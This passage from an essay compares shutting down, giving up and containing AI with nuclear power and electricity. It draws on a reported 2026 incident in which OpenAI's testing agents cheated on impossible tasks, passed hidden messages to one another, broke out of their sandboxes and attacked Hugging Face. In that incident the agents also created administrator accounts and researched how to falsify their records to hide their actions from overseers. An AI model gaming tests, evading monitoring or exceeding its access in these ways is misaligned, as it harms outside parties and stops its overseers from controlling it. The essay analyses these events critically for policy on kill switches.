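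The reactors running at Fukushima shut down as designed, but the fuel kept producing decay heat, and the disaster followed when operators could not keep it cool. The question for AI is whether a system would also leave something that has to be managed after it is switched off.

### What there is to unplug

A single data centre switches off more like a lamp than a reactor. Its chips stop computing as soon as they lose power, and cool down by themselves. Switching it off also means disconnecting the batteries and diesel generators that keep it running during a power cut. The model weights stay on the storage drives, so the operator can start the model again later.

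A large hosted model usually runs in several data centres at once. If one fails, software sends customers' requests to the others, so cutting the power to one building may only make the service slower. The company can stop the whole service much more easily through its own software, but it needs a complete list of where the model is running, including test versions and models derived from it. It cannot switch off copies that other people hold.

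Agents complicate shutdown because they act on other people's computers. When the developer cuts the power, an agent stops making decisions, but any program it has already started on somebody else's machine keeps running until the owner finds it. A password it has stolen and posted somewhere still works until someone changes it.

These leftovers are AI's closest equivalent to decay heat, but they differ from it in two ways. A programmer can delete a file instantly, while nobody can speed up radioactive decay. But engineers know where a reactor's heat is and can calculate how fast it will fall, whereas a stolen password is just as dangerous after a month, and the people at risk may not know it was stolen.

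### The OpenAI agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit weaknesses in software. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Researchers launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from the internet.

The fullest outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent parts of six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were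 impossible because of flaws in the test, and were looking for ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

The break-in began on 11 July. At about 01:30 GMT on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once. By early that day, all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis had picked out as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them, but could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of these tried passwords that no longer worked. One treated the lockout as a temporary fault and waited.

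On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An alert about something else on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they linked the agents to the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report. They then stopped the tests and began removing what the agents had left behind. OpenAI made the incident public the next day.

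The attack on Hugging Face went unnoticed at OpenAI for about eight days, but the wider misbehaviour lasted much longer. OpenAI's agents had started leaving each other unauthorised notes in mid-May, about ten weeks before the company grasped what was happening. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using the notes, and instances of forbidden internet access. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) treats this as one of several missed chances. The BBC article *Why some experts increasingly fear AI will take over* (Tidy, 2026) says that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had been "secretly out of control for months before anyone noticed", though "before anyone noticed" is a little too strong given what the OpenAI team saw.

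The evidence has gaps. The independent investigators looked mainly at one week in July, and had so many long records that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". They are careful about this, and their main findings agree with OpenAI's own account. But neither report explains the cause of the sudden stop on 12 July, which matters a good deal here.

### Noticing, deciding and acting in time

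Cutting the agents off was easy. Most of them stopped on the morning of 12 July, hundreds in the middle of a break-in. Whatever stopped them was probably not a response to the attack, since OpenAI's staff did not know about it then. The shutdown supports Vermeer's claim that a local off switch is technically trivial, at least for agents running on their developer's own computers.

Noticing the behaviour was much harder. OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised it as unsafe, but researchers had switched many of them off to measure the models' full capabilities. That is an understandable way to run a test, but it meant the company had the least supervision over agents it had asked to practise hacking.

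On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, in which agents were already leaving messages and probing the internal network. The staff on call could have stopped the run, but they misjudged how serious the activity was and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal system, responders found that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down. OpenAI fixed the weakness it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents found another way to communicate within about a day. The company notes that it had trained the research model during the weeks when agents could use the earlier message board, so the model may have learned the habit then. If it did, replacing the compromised system could not have removed the habit.

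Speed was another problem. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A circuit breaker acts in a fraction of a second and control rods in a few seconds, both much faster than the dangers they guard against. A committee that needs a day to agree would have been too slow. Hugging Face shut the agents out six days before OpenAI's staff saw the alert that led them to the attack. The owner of the computers under attack may therefore be able to stop the agents soonest, which is a good argument for ordinary security.

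The problem also continued after the agents that caused it had stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. During the clean-up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every system that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI had strong reasons to search thoroughly, yet it still took more than a week to find everything that was running.

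Experts disagree about how alarming the incident was. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, as saying that the agent had "not gone rogue". Woodward thought it had done what it was asked to do and cheated along the way. Tidy reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, thought the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra's judgement rests on far more evidence, because Woodward was speaking in July, before the investigators had described how hundreds of agents organised themselves. But a takeover would require agents that people could not shut down, and people could still shut these agents down. The agents did research ways to falsify their own records, because they expected the scoring system to read them, and falsified records would also hide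 their actions from the people who would have to stop them.

### Proposals for a kill switch

In a BBC interview published on 14 September 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic was asked whether his company could shut down its systems. He said that most AI companies, including his own, had ways to do so. He asked whether companies should be required to have a kill switch, and whether an outside party should be able to verify it (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*). He suggested that society might eventually want rules about this.

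Verifying that an off switch works is more valuable than requiring one. Companies already say they have a switch, so a law that only required one might change very little. The columnist Wallis (2026) argues in *Mandatory kill switch for AI* that people trust an off switch once they have seen it work. In an unannounced test, an inspector could watch a company shut down a large model, time it, and then search for copies still running. Such a test should catch cases like the version that OpenAI found on 29 July.

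Before Clark spoke, and two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

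According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, an order could follow a loss of control, or unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a model, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. Lieu stresses that the government would restrict a system first and shut it down only if lesser measures were not enough. He argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. He is surely right, as the confusion at OpenAI in June and July illustrates.

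But the bill would probably have done little about the attack on Hugging Face. The Secretary can't order a company to stop something the company hasn't noticed, and by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, the attack had been over for a week. Tom's Hardware also describes the orders as applying to deployed models, and OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage. The bill is better suited to a slower emergency in which the harm is obvious and the company is reluctant to act.

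Companies are likely to be reluctant to shut down their own systems. Vermeer told Hall that their incentives are "just not aligned to use a kill switch", because they would lose business in a shutdown. De Backer (2026), in *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, likewise complains that the people able to shut a system down would lose the most by doing so. OpenAI did stop all training and use of its research model on 25 July, but that model had no paying customers.

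Developers could also try to train models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The second habit would have been very useful in July, since many of those agents had impossible tasks and should have reported failure. But training a model to follow a rule doesn't guarantee that it will. In a post that Tidy quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company's agents "went against the spirit of the values they were taught". A switch is more dependable if the model accepts shutdown, but it is still necessary in case the training fails.

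### Objections to a mandate

In the Washington Examiner article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue that requiring a kill switch would do more harm than good. They describe a rogue AI that disables air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators, and they call such scenarios good science fiction but a bad basis for policy. The lockout is less far-fetched than it sounds, given that OpenAI's models created administrator accounts for themselves, although OpenAI never lost the ability to shut the models down. The worry that a kill switch could cause a disaster is reasonable. If hospitals or power companies rely on a model, a sudden shutdown could hurt people, and a switch that stops the model everywhere would be an attractive target for hackers.

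These dangers are a reason to design the switch carefully. Nuclear plants have control rods even though an unnecessary shutdown is expensive, and their owners arrange for other power stations to take over. Kahana's idea of a kill switch is similar. He described to Hall a set of measures that can stop a system, isolate it or "safely degrade" it. A company could, for example, take away an agent's internet access while leaving it able to answer a doctor's questions.

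Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. This criticism applies only partly to the House bill, which names an official and some thresholds. But "loss of control" is a much vaguer threshold than ten deaths. The staff who saw the alert on 27 June could have disagreed in good faith about whether it showed a loss of control.

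Politicians have also been wary of kill switches. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a kill-switch bill from his fellow Republican John Kennedy, citing its risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which takes Paul's side. On 7 September, Tidy listed Britain among the countries exploring a mandatory switch. A week later, *UK government rejects calls for an AI 'kill switch'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the government had turned the idea down.

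Some proposals would avoid the need for a quick decision. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none arrived. Like a reactor whose control rods are held up by electromagnets, the chip would stop unless something actively kept it running. This would work even if an AI system had locked its operators out, provided the system could not forge the message. It would not affect chips already in use without the feature. It would also give whoever sends the message power over every hospital, bank and company that depends on those chips, and a fault in the transmitter could stop all the chips within a minute.

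## Can a society give up a technology it depends on?

A hospital whose AI system stopped would need another way of working, and so would a country that chose to give up AI. Altman thinks no country can sensibly make that choice, which is why he called using AI "not negotiable". No modern country has given up electricity, while several have closed all their nuclear power stations. The usual contrast between the two technologies suggests the opposite, that electricity should be easy to give up and nuclear technology hard.

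### Losing electricity

In February 2021 a severe winter storm disabled power stations across Texas as people were turning up their heating. The grid operator cut off 20,000 megawatts of demand to keep the grid from collapsing, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

The state's final count was 246 deaths. Of these people, 161 died of hypothermia, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, and 25 because an existing illness got worse, for example when their dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped (Insurance Journal, 2022). The count also includes 22 deaths on dangerous roads, which a working grid would probably not have prevented. But it may miss many others, since death certificates often don't mention power cuts. BuzzFeed estimated that the true toll was four or five times the state's tally, which was then 151 (Texas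 Tribune, 2022). That would mean roughly 600 to 750 deaths.

Cold weather kills people even when the power stays on, so these totals overstate how many people the blackout alone killed. Nursing homes allow a better comparison because the storm hit all of them but only some lost power or water. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* reports that 231 of 1,174 Texas homes lost power or water, and that mortality was slightly higher in those homes.

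The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was much shorter, lasting around ten hours, and happened in spring. Officials reported eight deaths. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared the number of deaths with the number normally expected. It estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over the following two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300, particularly among women aged 85 and over. It found no increase in Portugal. Spain's own monitoring system estimated 84 extra deaths on one day and 83 on the next, according to *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*. The close agreement adds only limited support, because both analyses count deaths in the same country on the same days.

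These are the effects of losing electricity without warning. Planning the withdrawal ten years ahead would not make life without electricity much easier, because preparation helps only if there is something to switch to. Nothing else can run a dialysis machine, a telephone network and a city's water pumps.

### Leaving nuclear power

Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum. Lithuania closed its last one in 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union. Taiwan closed its last one in 2025. Germany had much more to replace, because nuclear power supplied over a fifth of its electricity in 2010.

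German governments changed their plans several times while phasing out nuclear power. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity the reactors could produce. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then abandoned the extension within months, after the Fukushima accident. Eight reactors closed permanently in 2011, and the others were to follow by the end of 2022. When Russia cut its gas supplies, the government let the last three run until 15 April 2023.

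The German government agreed to pay nuclear plant owners about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. The harm to people's health was probably much larger. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly records to estimate which power stations would have run if the reactors had stayed open. It found that coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output, at a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. The estimate covers the early years of the phase-out, when Germany had less wind and solar power.

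Germany stopped producing spent fuel when it closed its reactors, but it still has to dispose of the fuel it had already used. About 1,900 containers of highly radioactive waste will eventually need a permanent underground store. The government had meant to choose a site by 2031, but the agency in charge now expects the search to take until at least the 2040s.

Japan's withdrawal was quicker and less deliberate. The country had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident. Afterward, their owners shut the surviving ones one by one for routine inspections and could not get permission to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. Two ran again for about a year, and then Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

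The government estimated that replacing the reactors' output cost an extra ¥3.6 trillion (about $36 billion at the time) in imported fuel in the 2013 financial year alone. Electricity prices rose, and some people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's largest cities between 2011 and 2014. That figure depends on how well the study separated the effect of prices from everything else that changed after the disaster.

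By the end of 2024, Japanese utilities had restarted 14 reactors. They could do so because they had maintained the plants and kept many of their staff. They had also decided to scrap 21 others, and Japan still has no permanent store for its nuclear waste. Germany is dismantling its plants, so returning to nuclear power would mostly mean building new ones. How easily a country can reverse its withdrawal from a technology therefore depends a good deal on what it does with the idle equipment.

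Neither country had to give up electricity. Coal, gas and wind supplied the same current, so existing appliances kept working. The comparison with AI should also distinguish between replacing the source of a service and giving up the service altogether. Replacing one company's model with another's is much easier than going back to working without any AI.

### How lock-in happens

Economists use the term lock-in when past choices and investments make a technology costly to replace. It usually begins with sunk investment, money that the owner can't get back. Suppose an existing power station produces electricity at €70 a megawatt-hour, of which €40 pays for building the plant and €30 for running it. A different kind of station would cost €60 in all. Someone building from scratch would choose the second. But the owner of the old plant has already paid to build it and would save only €30 by closing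 it, so the owner keeps it rather than spend €60 on a replacement.

People then buy or build things that work only with the technology they have chosen, such as single-storey factories designed for electric motors. Next, workers who know the old method retire, and colleges stop teaching it. Finally, suppliers, regulators and customers settle on shared standards, so anyone who abandons the technology alone loses access to shared spare parts and trained staff. By then, even a firm that regrets its choice may find it cheaper to keep the technology.

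The economist Robin Cowan (1990) described a case of this in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry away heat and slow neutrons. In the 1950s this was one of several promising designs. Canada was developing reactors that used heavy water, and Britain and France preferred graphite and gas. But the US Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose light water. Its contractors, Westinghouse and General Electric, learned at public expense how to build them.

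When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, the light-water reactor was the design that engineers knew best. In the 1960s two companies sold light-water plants at fixed prices, and lost money on them, to build up a market. The companies learned from each plant, and each one made the next buyer more confident. At the end of the decade France abandoned its own reactor design and adopted light water. Cowan argued that by the time other designs were ready to compete, light water was too well established to displace, although many engineers and economists thought it inferior.

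The claim that light-water reactors were inferior is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody built the alternatives in comparable numbers, so their advantages were partly theoretical, and Britain's later gas-cooled reactors were notoriously slow and expensive to build. Cowan's explanation of how light water won doesn't depend on this claim, because an early lead can make a design dominant even if it isn't the best.

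The German reactors that closed after 2011 were all light-water reactors. This design had displaced nearly all other reactor designs, but Germany could still give it up because light-water reactors also had to compete with coal and wind. Lock-in is always relative to some alternative. With AI, a company might be unable to leave one supplier cheaply even though its country could do without that supplier. Or a company might be able to change suppliers in an afternoon but no longer be able to work without AI.

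### How much people depend on AI

In early May 2026, 19.8 percent of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was about 40 percent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 34 percent in finance and insurance, and 14 percent in retail. Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37 percent. The national share was far lower in the summer of 2025, but some of the growth comes from a change in the survey. In November 2025, the bureau stopped asking only about AI used to produce goods and services and began asking about its use in "any business function".

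Individual workers use AI more than these figures suggest. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. Some of them probably use it without their employer's knowledge or encouragement.

Researchers can best measure whether people depend on a technology, rather than just use it, by taking it away. Italy's privacy regulator unintentionally created such a test in spring 2023, when its order led OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days, then recovered. Meanwhile, more people in Italy looked for ways around the block. Programmers had been using ChatGPT for only a few months, so most still remembered how to work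 without it.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten frequent users in South Korea who were asked to go without language models for four working days. They wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. They found web searches laborious, put tasks off and accepted lower standards in their writing. A junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". A student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due that week. But some found colleagues more helpful than chatbots, and several felt prouder of what they produced. The researchers chose people who already scored as dependent, and most were students, so the study describes what dependence is like but doesn't show how common it is.

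Workers who lose a tool can end up less productive than they were before they had it. In a field experiment described in *Beyond Code* (2025), programmers with an AI assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. If their skills had stayed the same, losing the assistant would cut their output by about a fifth, returning it to its original level. If they had forgotten some of what they knew, their output would fall below that level. Software engineers interviewed for *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) mostly expected the milder outcome, and said they would be slower without language models.

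Giving up AI may be harder than expected because people may lose skills while relying on it. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The doctors were not randomly assigned, and the patients may have differed, but the drop is large enough to worry about. A patient is worse off if the software fails and the doctor has lost the habit of looking carefully.

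Outages show how people cope for an hour or two. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, recorded 6 days of high disruption to AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the same quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. During one failure of Anthropic's Claude, a start-up founder joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90 percent, and others said Claude had become like "electricity" for their work, as reported in NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop" In Silicon Valley*. These are jokes and complaints by enthusiastic users, and their unfinished code was a less serious problem than the loss of electricity in Texas.

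### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time.

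The programmer Simon Willison ran a script that greeted Fable about once a minute. Just before 10 p.m. in Washington, he got a reply. A minute later, he got an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had taken under five hours to withdraw a product it described as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

Most users could switch to another model, since Anthropic's other models and its competitors' kept working. Developers who had been testing Fable went back to the older Opus models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*. This was a step down for programmers, though they had been using the weaker models the week before. Fable had solved 80.3 percent of the problems on one software engineering test, compared with 58.6 percent for GPT-5.5.

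People who defend computer systems had the strongest complaint. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes a letter in which more than a hundred executives told the government it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Even their loss was partial, because early users kept access to Mythos Preview, an older version that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations, according to Outlook Business. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Some federal agencies were thus among the first to get the model back, even though President Trump had ordered them in February to stop using Anthropic's models. Fable returned on 1 July.

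Some customers moved to other companies' models. On OpenRouter, which lets programmers switch between hundreds of models, Anthropic had 19.1 percent of traffic in the week before Fable's launch, according to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026). Its share rose to 20.7 percent in the week of the launch and fell to 17.6 percent by the end of June. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, helped raise the GLM models' share from almost nothing to 6.7 percent. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions* reports that use of Chinese models on OpenRouter more than doubled in a month.

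The withdrawal probably caused only some of this. GLM-5.2 was new, good and far cheaper than Fable, and would have attracted customers anyway. OpenRouter users are also unusually easy to lose, because they chose a service designed for switching. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July despite the interruption (Hammond, 2026, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). By late August Fable accounted for only about 11 percent of American businesses' spending on Anthropic's tools, mainly because it was expensive and older models could handle most tasks.

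### A longer or wider withdrawal

The withdrawal of Fable in June was a poor test of lock-in, because Fable had been available for only three days and hardly anyone had reorganised their work around it. Older models were also still available, so the withdrawal was like closing a new power station in its first week while all the old ones kept running.

A longer ban on a well-established model would be harder to adjust to. Moving a company's AI systems to another model usually takes several months, a former manager at Hugging Face told Chen and Soni of Reuters. The company has to retest its instructions, reconnect its databases and satisfy its lawyers. Some banks and government contractors would refuse a Chinese model however cheap it was. Still, a business with a few months' notice could switch at some expense, so this is closer to Germany replacing its reactors than to Texas losing its grid.

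Losing every American hosted model at once would be much worse. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all failing for the same 93 minutes (Ticong, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*), so customers who had arranged to switch among them gained nothing. Open-weight models would still run on other computers, but there might not be enough computers to meet demand. In the last week of June, Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, 78 percent more than the roughly 14 trillion handled by American models. Moving all the American traffic to the Chinese models would have increased their load by more than half. The wider market relies far more on American companies, so the shortage there would be greater.

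European politicians were alarmed in June mainly because the decision was not theirs. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that the French politician Gabriel Attal compared the decision to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. According to the article, the immediate harm would be small because European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public administration or critical infrastructure. The harm would grow if a ban lasted and other models fell further behind. That seems right, and it would also grow as more offices came to rely on AI.

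If a country had to do without AI, its people would have to do the work themselves, as nearly all of them did before 2022. In 2026 most still could, though software companies would struggle more than shops. Similarly, American factory owners who had bought electric motors by around 1900 could still have gone back to steam, but twenty years later many could not. Altman's claim that using AI is "not negotiable" is therefore not yet true of most workplaces, but it could become true if employers stop training people to work without it.

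A company can find out before an emergency how dependent it has become on AI. Ticong suggests temporarily removing the main model from a task and checking that employees can finish it with the backup. Repeating the exercise with no model would test whether they still have the skills to do the task themselves. The company would lose some output that day, much as Japan's utilities paid to maintain reactors that produced nothing for years.

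## Can the spread of a technology be contained or undone?

A hospital can stop using AI on its own, but containing a technology means getting other people to go without something they may badly want, and then checking that they do. Governments have tried this with nuclear technology for eighty years, with mixed results, and have never seriously tried it with electricity. Their chances with AI depend largely on whether it requires anything like the scarce material that makes nuclear control possible.

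### How inspectors keep track of a metal

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers want about 90 percent. Raising the share is laborious because uranium-235 behaves chemically like the rest of the uranium and is only about 1 percent lighter. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in thousands of centrifuges, each of which raises the share only slightly. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside reactor fuel, but extracting it requires dissolving the fuel by remote control behind thick shielding.

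Both routes need an industrial plant and unusual equipment, which intelligence services and export officials can look for, though they don't always find them quickly. Iran had been building an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom for years before American, British and French leaders revealed it in 2009.

In most countries, IAEA safeguards start from the government's own declaration of what nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators keep accounts, rather like a bank's, and inspectors compare them with what they can count, weigh and sample. The basic sum is:

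material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships out 100 kg. It should end with 520 kg. If inspectors measure 511 kg, they have to find out whether the missing 9 kg is stuck in the pipes, was secretly removed, or is a measurement error.

The IAEA's threshold for concern is a "significant quantity", which its glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device ...". That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235). The agency estimates that a country with the factories ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, one to three months for used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched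 uranium. Inspectors therefore check separated plutonium much more often than ordinary reactor fuel.

A bomb can be made with less nuclear material than the IAEA's "significant quantity", which people often mistake for the minimum, as Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy uses a figure of 4 kg. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The significant quantity therefore partly reflects the agency's budget, not just physics.

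Accounting has limits in a large plant. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent could fail to account for 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, through measurement error alone. Operators can also cheat by substituting dummy fuel or by borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. The agency therefore also uses cameras, seals and dust samples.

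By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. Its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities in 2024 (IAEA, 2025). But in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, safeguards cover only selected facilities, so inspectors scrutinize countries without nuclear weapons most closely.

Nuclear inspectors can report a diversion of material but cannot stop one. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the attacks wrecked buildings but left inspectors less sure where Iran's enriched uranium was. The head of the IAEA later said that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but he told the agency's board that November that the status of the uranium still needed "urgently to be addressed".

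### Nobody tried to contain electricity

Governments mostly spent money to spread electricity. The Soviet Union adopted a national electrification plan in 1920, and from 1935 the United States lent farmers' cooperatives the money to build their own power lines. Containing electricity would have been nearly impossible, since a generator needs little more than magnets, copper wire and something to turn it. Governments have occasionally tried to withhold particular equipment. The European Union banned sales of power-station equipment to Crimea after Russia annexed it, but turbines made by the German company Siemens turned up there in 2017.

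The history of electricity is weak evidence that containment fails, because hardly anyone had a reason to try to contain electricity. It is better evidence about ordinary AI services, which suppliers want to sell and most governments want their citizens to have. But it is little help to someone who wants to keep one dangerous ability away from a few people.

### The Baruch Plan

The boldest plan to contain nuclear technology came in March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the American government by consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued that inspections alone would be inadequate because a country could run legitimate plants and divert material from them for weapons. It proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. The authority would place the plants in different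 countries, so that no country could seize them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, partly because Congress liked him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's work. His version left mining to private companies and promised violators "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which members of the UN Security Council could not veto. It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, well before the Americans gave up anything important.

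The Soviet Union's counter-proposal reversed the order. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any, so it would have to disarm first and then rely on Soviet good faith. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A plan for worldwide control could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

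The veto hardly mattered, though much of the argument had been about it. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could decide whether to go to war regardless of the voting rules. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, saw a more serious problem in the order of the steps. He thought the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, which were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviets to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

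Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better diplomacy. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to aim their bombs, and Stalin wouldn't accept that. Many American officials were also unwilling to give up the bomb while the Soviet army was so much larger than their own forces in Europe. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

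Both of those problems would arise in an agreement on AI. A country that is ahead will want its rivals to open their data centres before it slows down, and the rivals will want it to slow down first. An inspector who can see enough of a data centre to know what is being trained there may also learn how to train it, or how to attack the building. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI may be more difficult to control because its accident risks are harder to picture than a ruined city, and because control would disrupt far more of industry.

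The 1946 plan let countries keep power reactors on the assumption that experts could "denature" the fuel, making it useless for bombs. That turned out to be impossible. Proposals to release powerful open-weight models rely on a similar assumption when they call for safeguards that users can't remove. So far, users have been able to remove safeguards cheaply.

### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, required much less of the great powers. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they kept what the treaty calls an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

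Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that this bargain became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other. Both then had more to gain from keeping the bomb away from third countries than from competing over who got it. Boudreaux and colleagues see no equivalent yet in AI, because the leading governments don't agree on what a stable balance would look like.

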